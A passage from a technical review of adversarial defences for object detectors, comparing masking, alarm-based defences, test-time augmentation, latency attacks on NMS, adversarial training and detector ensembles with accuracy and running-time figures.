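| Mask R-CNN (Swin), PASCAL VOC | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin), COCO | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
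| YOLOR, KITTI | 93.2% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

The defence lowers AP on ordinary images by at most 1.4 points, far less than smoothing with Gaussian noise does, although the two methods protect against different attacks. The KITTI figure of 82.3% is higher than the detector's ordinary recall of 80% because certification with $T = 0$ accepts looser boxes than the usual IoU test.

The last column applies to patterned clothing. It also gives the guarantee against a patch placed anywhere, because a patch on the object is the hardest case. When the average also includes stricter values of $T$, certified recall for YOLOR on PASCAL VOC falls to about 4% for a patch on the object and about 35% for a patch far from it. Some of these failures are unavoidable, since 9.7% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 47.2% of those in COCO are smaller than the patch.

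A variant of the method guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, but only against far patches. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects on PASCAL VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

Patch size matters less than position. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed certified recall for far and close patches, but gradually reduced it for patches on the object. The number of lines matters too, although going beyond 30 added little.

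The certification test requires the true bounding box and an assumed patch size. Researchers can therefore use it to score the defence on labelled images, but a system on the road can't determine which of its detections are certified.

### Raising an alarm instead

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), ObjectSeeker's predecessor, introduced the alarm system mentioned earlier. Alongside the ordinary detector, a second model divides the image into overlapping regions 33 pixels wide and collects evidence for an object from each one. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch only about 8 by 8 of the 48 by 48 regions. The model also sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch can remove evidence from the regions it touches but can't cancel evidence from the others.

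The system raises an alarm when a cluster of evidence matches none of the detector's boxes. If the detector reports a box that the second model missed, the system accepts the box. This rule keeps accuracy on ordinary images high even though the second model misses many objects.

Xiang and colleagues compared ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard on PASCAL VOC using YOLOR and the same 1% patch. They ignored class labels, which DetectorGuard can't certify. ObjectSeeker certified 61.9% of objects against far patches and 21.5% against patches on the object, while DetectorGuard certified 32.7% and 12.0%. DetectorGuard's guarantee is also less useful, because an alarm counts as a success even if the system never finds the object. But DetectorGuard needs only about twice as much computation as the detector alone, and Xiang and colleagues found that it certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when computation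 was limited to less than about 20 times that of a single pass.

False alarms are another drawback. Xiang and Mittal report them on 1.7% of KITTI driving images with YOLOv4, which would mean about ten a minute at ten frames a second.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, add something to the copy instead of hiding part of it. When a patch suppresses a person's box, the detector usually still gives that box a weak score. The method looks for such boxes (with a score above 0.05 for YOLO detectors but too low to be reported) and pastes a small "defensive patch" nearby. There are two types:

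- A *canary* is a picture of an object such as a zebra, trained so that the detector finds it in ordinary images but misses it near an adversarial patch. A missing zebra triggers the alarm.
- A *woodpecker* is a pattern trained to counteract the adversarial patch. If a new person appears once the woodpecker is in place, the system raises the alarm.

The table shows the team's own comparison, over four patch attacks and five detectors, with F1 scores calculated for alarms instead of boxes.

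| Defence | F1 score | False alarms on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 0.458 | 15.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.807 | 28.2% |
| Canary | 0.948 | 4.9% |
| Woodpecker | 0.885 | 1.4% |
| Canary, then woodpecker | 0.964 | 5.5% |

ObjectSeeker returns bounding boxes rather than alarms, so its false-alarm rate here depends on how Feng and colleagues converted its output into alarms. Its F1 score on photographs of people holding printed patches was between 0.80 and 0.99. This suggests that masking exposes many real patches that no certificate covers, at least when the attacker has not designed the patch to defeat masking.

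The defensive patches come with no guarantee. The system is meant to choose the type and position of the canary at random so that an attacker can't prepare for it, but the results in the table come from a zebra in a fixed central position. Feng and colleagues report that informed attackers could not completely bypass the randomised version in tests on 688 images, which still allows for partial success. With five positions and five kinds of canary, there would be only 25 combinations, few enough for an attacker to average over all of them. Random placement also gives no protection against a patch that pushes every score around the person below 0.05, because the method then finds nowhere to put a canary and treats the image as safe.

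### What masking can't do

ObjectSeeker protects against patches that hide objects. But it reports every box from the original image, including any object that a patch fabricates, and masked copies in which the patch is still visible can add more fabricated objects. It only partly solves mislabelling. If a patch makes the detector call a stop sign something else, the filter keeps the correct label from a masked copy because it compares only boxes of the same class. But the wrong label also stays in the list, and the system has to choose between the two.

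To remove false boxes, Xiang and Mittal suggest running a robust image classifier on the contents of each box and deleting any box it labels as background. They do not certify this step, and it can fail if the patch fills most of the false box. The output may then still show an object where the patch is.

Several patches, such as patterned shirts worn by a group of people, are harder to mask than one. A half-image mask removes two patches only if both are on the same side of the mask's edge. If there is one on each side of a person at chest height, the clean copies show only what is above or below them. Xiang and colleagues combined 40 masks in pairs, which gave about 530 different copies once duplicates and blank images were removed. Against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, certified recall for YOLOR was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches on the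 object. These figures come from 200 PASCAL VOC images and a small sample of the possible positions, so they are not a full guarantee.

Masks also hide parts of the object along with the patch. If a patch 50 pixels square sits in the centre of an object 100 pixels square, three quarters of the object is still visible, but any half-image mask that removes the patch leaves at most one quarter. Methods that locate the patch first, such as Segment and Complete, can fit the mask to it and keep all three quarters, but they have to recognise the patch. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Segment and Complete had an F1 score of 0.828 on the attacks used to train it and 0.037 on others.

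## Clean accuracy, running time and the alternatives

Test-time augmentation usually makes a detector slightly more accurate on ordinary images but several times slower. Ultralytics measured both effects on YOLOv5x, the largest YOLOv5 model, using COCO validation images and a Tesla P100 GPU.

| Measure | One copy, 640 pixels | Flip and three sizes, 832 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 50.4% | 51.6% |
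| AP, small objects | 35.1% | 36.1% |
| Precision | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Recall | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Inference per image | 22.4 ms | 80.6 ms |
| NMS per image | 1.4 ms | 2.7 ms |

The augmented run also started from a larger image, so without a run at 832 pixels and no augmentation, it's unclear how much of the 1.2-point gain came from the copies. The two effects on running time are easier to separate. An 832-pixel square image has 1.69 times the area of a 640-pixel one, so a single pass should take about 38 ms. The measured time is only 2.1 times that, presumably because some of the copies were smaller than full size.

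Precision fell and recall rose, as one would expect from pooling boxes.

YOLOv5's test-time augmentation merges the copies' outputs just before NMS, a step that some detectors lack. Adding NMS to merge the copies lowered DINO's accuracy but raised that of CenterNet, which normally finds objects as peaks in a heat map. RT-DETR, the transformer-based detector that *Synthetica* trained for robots, always returns 300 boxes. Six copies of an image would produce 1,800, most with low scores, so the merging rule would need a sensible confidence threshold.

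### When copies add little or do harm

The four-copy experiment in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* shows how much the gain depends on the detector. The copies differed by at most one pixel in each direction. The last column gives the estimated AP on COCO if someone who knew the right answers picked the best single shift for each image.

| Detector | One copy | Four copies, merged with NMS | Best shift for each image |
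|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36.5% | 36.7% | 37.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6% | 38.4% | 39.4% |
| CenterNet | 34.6% | 35.6% | 36.3% |

All three detectors needed four times as much computation, but RetinaNet gained only 0.2 points. The extra time would be hard to justify by accuracy alone, at least for RetinaNet.

An average gain in accuracy can also hide many new errors. Shanmugam and colleagues examined the ImageNet predictions that averaging had changed from right to wrong, and found that crops were a common cause because they favour small or off-centre objects. A palace was misclassified as a "dome" when the crops emphasised its roof. Enlarging images caused other errors, because size helps to distinguish a leatherback turtle from a terrapin.

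On a dataset of flowers, averaging helped most with roses, whose petals look much the same in any crop. It did the most harm with bougainvilleas, probably because many crops left out the white stamen that identifies them. A detector could make a similar mistake if a crop showed only part of a bus.

Some sets of copies lower accuracy overall. In *Learning from Random Subspace Exploration*, Jelea, Belbachir and Leordeanu (2025) compared augmentation methods on CIFAR-100 (very small images in 100 classes), using 15 copies per image. Their vision transformer labelled 89.9% of the images correctly without copies. All seven existing methods lowered this figure. The mildest reduced it to 89.8%, rotation to about 88.7% and cropping to 86.6%. Their own method raised it to 90.1%. Cropping may do less harm to larger images, which have more detail to spare.

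Learned weights can limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Shanmugam and colleagues used labelled images to learn how much each copy should count, either overall or separately for each class, which raised accuracy by up to 2.5%. However, weights learned from ordinary images could weaken the defence, because they may favour the few copies on which the model is most accurate. An attacker would then need to fool the model only on those copies.

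### The time budget

For a convolutional detector, the time for one pass is roughly proportional to the number of pixels. If one pass on the original image takes $t_0$, then $K$ copies take about

$$T \approx t_0 \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{A_i}{A_0} + t_{\text{merge}}$$

where $A_i$ is the area of copy $i$, $A_0$ is the area of the original image and $t_{\text{merge}}$ is the time needed to merge the boxes. Suppose a system uses an image at half, full and one and a half times its width and height, each with and without a flip. The areas add up to $2 \times (0.25 + 1 + 2.25) = 7$, so the six copies cost as much as seven ordinary passes. The two enlarged copies account for 4.5 of them.

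Enlarging the image can increase computation even more in a transformer. If every patch attends to every other patch, the attention computation grows with the square of the image's area, so a copy 1.5 times as wide and high needs about five times as much.

The next table compares the running times of the main defences. The times are multiples of the 22.4 ms per image that Ultralytics measured for YOLOv5x and the roughly 4.3 ms that *Synthetica* reports for its fastest RT-DETR model. They assume full-size copies and leave out merging and, for the noisy copies, denoising.

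| Defence | Passes | YOLOv5x | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 22 ms | 4 ms |
| Original and flip | 2 | 45 ms | 9 ms |
| Four one-pixel shifts | 4 | 90 ms | 17 ms |
| Six full-size copies | 6 | 134 ms | 26 ms |
| Masked copies (ObjectSeeker) | 121 | 2.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Noisy copies (median smoothing) | 2,000 | 45 s | 9 s |

A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms to process each one. The faster detector could process six copies of a frame in that time, but the slower one could not process even two. Masking takes 2.7 seconds with YOLOv5x, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres. Smoothing takes 45 seconds, in which the same car travels more than 600 metres, so it suits offline checks better than driving.

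Cropping each masked copy to its visible part could halve the computation needed for masking. The two copies for each line show opposite sides of it, so together they contain one image's worth of pixels. With 60 lines plus the original, the total computation would equal 61 full-size passes instead of 121, although the fixed overhead of each pass would reduce the saving.

The YOLOv5x time is an average over batches of 32 images, so an image processed alone would probably take longer. A GPU often has spare capacity when it processes one image at a time, so running six copies of a frame as one batch may take less than six times as long as running one copy. Copies of different sizes have to be padded to a common size or run in separate batches.

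Memory limits how many augmented copies of an image the detector can process in one batch. The system stores the detector's weights only once, but the memory needed for intermediate results grows with the total number of pixels in the batch. Running the copies one after another needs less memory but loses the time saved by batching.

Merging is usually a small part of the total running time. NMS took 2.7 ms of the 83.5 ms that YOLOv5x needed for each augmented image, but an attacker can increase merging's share.

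### Latency attacks

NMS finishes quickly when many boxes cover the same few objects, because each round deletes many of the boxes. A latency attack is designed to produce many boxes that don't overlap. If none of 1,000 boxes overlap, NMS deletes nothing and has to make $1{,}000 \times 999/2$, or about 500,000, comparisons.

*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* describes three such attacks:

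- Daedalus raises the confidence of false boxes and shrinks them so that they no longer overlap. This reduces mAP to zero as well as slowing the detector. It takes at least a minute to compute for each image, so it isn't practical against live video.
- Phantom Sponges computes one universal perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame. It increases the number of boxes that reach NMS while reducing their size and overlap.
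- Overload directs the perturbation towards parts of the image with few objects, where there is room for more false boxes. It needs less computation than the other two.

Pooling boxes from several copies could make these attacks worse. The table shows the number of comparisons for a simple version of NMS, assuming all boxes have the same class and the false boxes within each copy don't overlap.

| Situation | Boxes | Comparisons |
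|---|---|---|
| One copy with 1,000 false boxes | 1,000 | 0.5 million |
| Six copies, false boxes in only one | 1,000 | 0.5 million |
| Six copies, the same 1,000 false boxes in each | 6,000 | 3 million |
| Six copies, 1,000 different false boxes in each | 6,000 | 18 million |
| Six copies of RT-DETR, all boxes kept | 1,800 | At most 1.6 million |

With six copies, the merging work can grow by a factor of up to 36, in addition to the extra passes. If the attack succeeds only in the original image, pooling adds almost nothing to the merging time. But an attacker who knows about the copies would try to put false boxes in different places in each one. GPUs make many comparisons in parallel, so the actual delay may grow more slowly than the number of comparisons.

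Phantom Sponges may survive some transformations even when the attacker hasn't planned for them. In tests by Winter and colleagues, a perturbation computed on YOLOv3 lowered that detector's mAP by 16% and that of Faster R-CNN, FCOS, DETR and YOLOX by 17–19%, though DINO lost only 2.3%. A perturbation that carries over so well to four other detectors probably doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. These figures measure accuracy rather than delay, and nobody seems to have timed the attack against merged copies.

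A majority vote doesn't prevent the delay. It may remove the false boxes, but only after the system has compared them with one another. Weighted boxes fusion has the same problem because it compares each new box with every existing cluster.

The simplest protection is to limit how many boxes each copy can contribute. RT-DETR has a built-in limit, which is why its worst case in the table is much lower. But if the false boxes score higher than the real ones, a limit discards the real ones, and the latency attack becomes a vanishing attack.

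The survey found only one defence designed against latency attacks, Underload. It trains the detector on attacked images using only the objectness part of the loss, so that the detector learns to ignore false objects in the background. The designers have to set the maximum number of boxes according to what the hardware can handle, so the protection depends on the machine.

### Cutting the cost

One way to save time is to use only a few well-chosen copies of each image. Shanmugam and colleagues describe earlier methods that do this for classifiers. Greedy Policy Search adds whichever transformation helps most at each step, and Shanmugam's group ran it with only three. Another method predicts which transformations will give the lowest loss on each image.

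These methods choose copies for accuracy on ordinary images. A defence also needs copies whose gradients differ, because similar copies fail under the same attack. A designer could test each candidate set against an attack on the whole system and keep the smallest set that performs well, but running so many attacks would take a lot of computation.

A system could also run the full set only when something looks wrong. Suppose it always processes the original and a flipped copy, and runs four more copies only if the two disagree. If 5% of ordinary images trigger this, the average cost is

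$$2 + 0.05 \times 4 = 2.2$$

passes instead of six. However, an attack that fools the first two copies in the same way never triggers the other four. An attacker could also make the two copies disagree on every frame, which would raise the cost to six passes each time. A vehicle would therefore still need hardware fast enough for the full set, so the saving would be mainly in energy.

Distillation removes the extra passes by training one model to reproduce the merged output. Jelea and colleagues apply it to a method called Generalized Test-Time Augmentation, which uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the training images vary. The method describes each new image by its position along these directions, adds random noise to that position and turns the result back into an image. It repeats this several times, runs the model on each copy and averages the outputs.

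The average then serves as the label for training the original model on new, unlabelled images. For segmentation, the training loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, y_{ij} \log p_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = 1 - s_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the merged output at pixel $(i,j)$, $p_{ij}$ is the new model's prediction and $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the copies' outputs. Pixels on which the copies disagree count for less, because the team found that greater disagreement went with larger errors.

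The team tested this on murky underwater videos of salmon. The copies raised a segmentation model's best IoU from 92.0% to 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for an ensemble of 15 separately trained models. The distilled model needed only a single pass to match the copies. In fish counting, the average error fell from 1.5 fish per frame to 1.3 with the copies and 1.2 after distillation. The segmentation test set had only 30 frames from two videos, so these small differences are uncertain.

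Jelea and colleagues did not distil a model that outputs boxes or test any attacks. There is good reason to doubt that a distilled detector would keep the protection, because it sees only one version of each image and the attacker no longer has to fool several copies at once. Training on ordinary images also teaches the detector to reproduce the merged output only on images of that kind, not on attacked ones. Adding attacked images to the training would address this and make the method a form of adversarial training.

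### Adversarial training

Adversarial training moves most of the cost from running the detector to training it. Winter and colleagues (published in February 2026) took a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO, trained it further on attacked images from PASCAL VOC 2007, and tested it on other images from the same dataset. They used four attacks:

- OSFD distorts the detector's internal features and can cause any kind of error.
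- EBAD changes labels, using several models to compute the perturbation.
- CAA also changes labels, using the objects that normally appear together in a scene.
- Phantom Sponges adds false boxes.

The table shows mAP, with EBAD and CAA at the strongest settings the team tested.

| Further training on | Ordinary images | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8% | 6.0% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 63.7% |
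| Ordinary images | 75.8% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
| EBAD images | 68.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| OSFD images | 73.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

The mixture gave the best overall protection but lowered mAP on ordinary images by 2.8 points. Using CAA perturbations in a quarter of the training images, instead of all of them, reduced mAP under OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0% and raised mAP on ordinary images by only about 2 points.

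These figures probably overstate the protection against an informed attacker. Several of the trained detectors scored higher on mildly attacked images than on unattacked ones. The detector trained on EBAD images, for instance, scored 70.0% under a weaker EBAD attack and 68.7% with no attack. That would be surprising if the team had recomputed the attack for the trained detector, so the perturbations were probably made for the original detector. The trained detectors may have learned to recognise those perturbations.

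Making the attacked images took 44 seconds per image with OSFD and 17 seconds with EBAD on the team's GPU. At those rates, the mixture for about 5,000 training images would take roughly 50 hours, before any training begins. The common alternative is to compute new perturbations as the detector trains. With a ten-step attack, each training step then needs about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* describes versions that reduce this computation by reusing gradients or taking a single attack step. According to the survey, adversarial training can also fit too closely to the attacks it uses. After training, though, the detector runs as fast as before.

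Winter and colleagues also report some of the most direct evidence that rescaling disrupts a perturbation made for a detector. They considered including AFOG, which attacks transformer-based detectors and resizes the image before perturbing it. DETR's mAP was 80.3% on ordinary images and 13.2% on attacked images at the size the attack used. Resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised it to 66.6%, recovering about four fifths of the loss without extra copies or merging. The attack allowed changes of up to 30 brightness levels but did not account for the resize.

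The team left AFOG out of the benchmark because it was so fragile, and excluded TOG for similar reasons. Untargeted TOG cut mAP from 78.7% to 1.9% on the YOLOv3 implementation it was computed on, but only from 75.8% to 59.5% on another. A defence based on transformed copies could look impressive against either attack simply because small changes break both attacks.

The OSFD attack would be a harder test. Its perturbations, computed on YOLOv3, lowered mAP by at least 84% on every detector in the benchmark except DINO, where the drop was 27%.

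### Ensembles of different detectors

FUSE, an ensemble that the survey describes, jointly trains detectors with different backbones and adds a loss term that encourages them to learn differently. At run time, each detector processes the image independently. An algorithm then checks which detections are consistent, groups their boxes and fuses each group.

According to the survey, FUSE defends against DAG, RAP, TOG and some patch attacks, and has a higher mAP on ordinary images than a single detector. Peng and colleagues built an ensemble of detectors with the same architecture and penalised similarity between the detectors' gradients during training. This penalty is aimed directly at the quantity $r$ in the averaging formula.

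Using several different detectors should protect better than running one detector on the same number of augmented copies of an image. By the averaging formula, an informed attack keeps about 92% of its effect against four flipped or slightly cropped copies, but only 50% against four models with unrelated gradients. Detectors trained on the same images will have somewhat related gradients, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

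FUSE's protection relies on attacks transferring poorly from one detector to another, so it may fail against an attacker who has all the detectors and can attack them together. According to the survey, strong adaptive attacks can get around ensembles, and Daedalus used a group of models to bypass defences.

The table compares the approaches. The results come from different tests, so they show the kind of trade-off rather than a ranking.

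| Approach | Evidence on attacked detectors | Ordinary images | Extra training | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped and rescaled copies | None for merged boxes under an informed attack | Up 1.2 AP points on YOLOv5x, partly from larger images | None | One per copy, more if enlarged |
| Distilled copies | None | Matches the copies on fish segmentation | Another round, on unlabelled images | 1 |
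| Adversarial training | mAP under OSFD rises from 6.6% to 68.9%, probably not recomputed | Down 2.8 mAP points | About 50 hours to make the images, plus training | 1 |
| Ensemble such as FUSE | Resists several published attacks | Higher mAP than one detector | Several detectors | One per detector |

The methods could work together. An adversarially trained detector might gain a little from flipped copies, as adversarially trained classifiers did, provided it is accurate on those copies. Nobody appears to have tested this on a detector against an attack on the whole system. In November 2025 the survey still listed combining ensembles with input transformations as a direction for future research. An ensemble of three detectors, each run on six copies, would need 18 passes per image.
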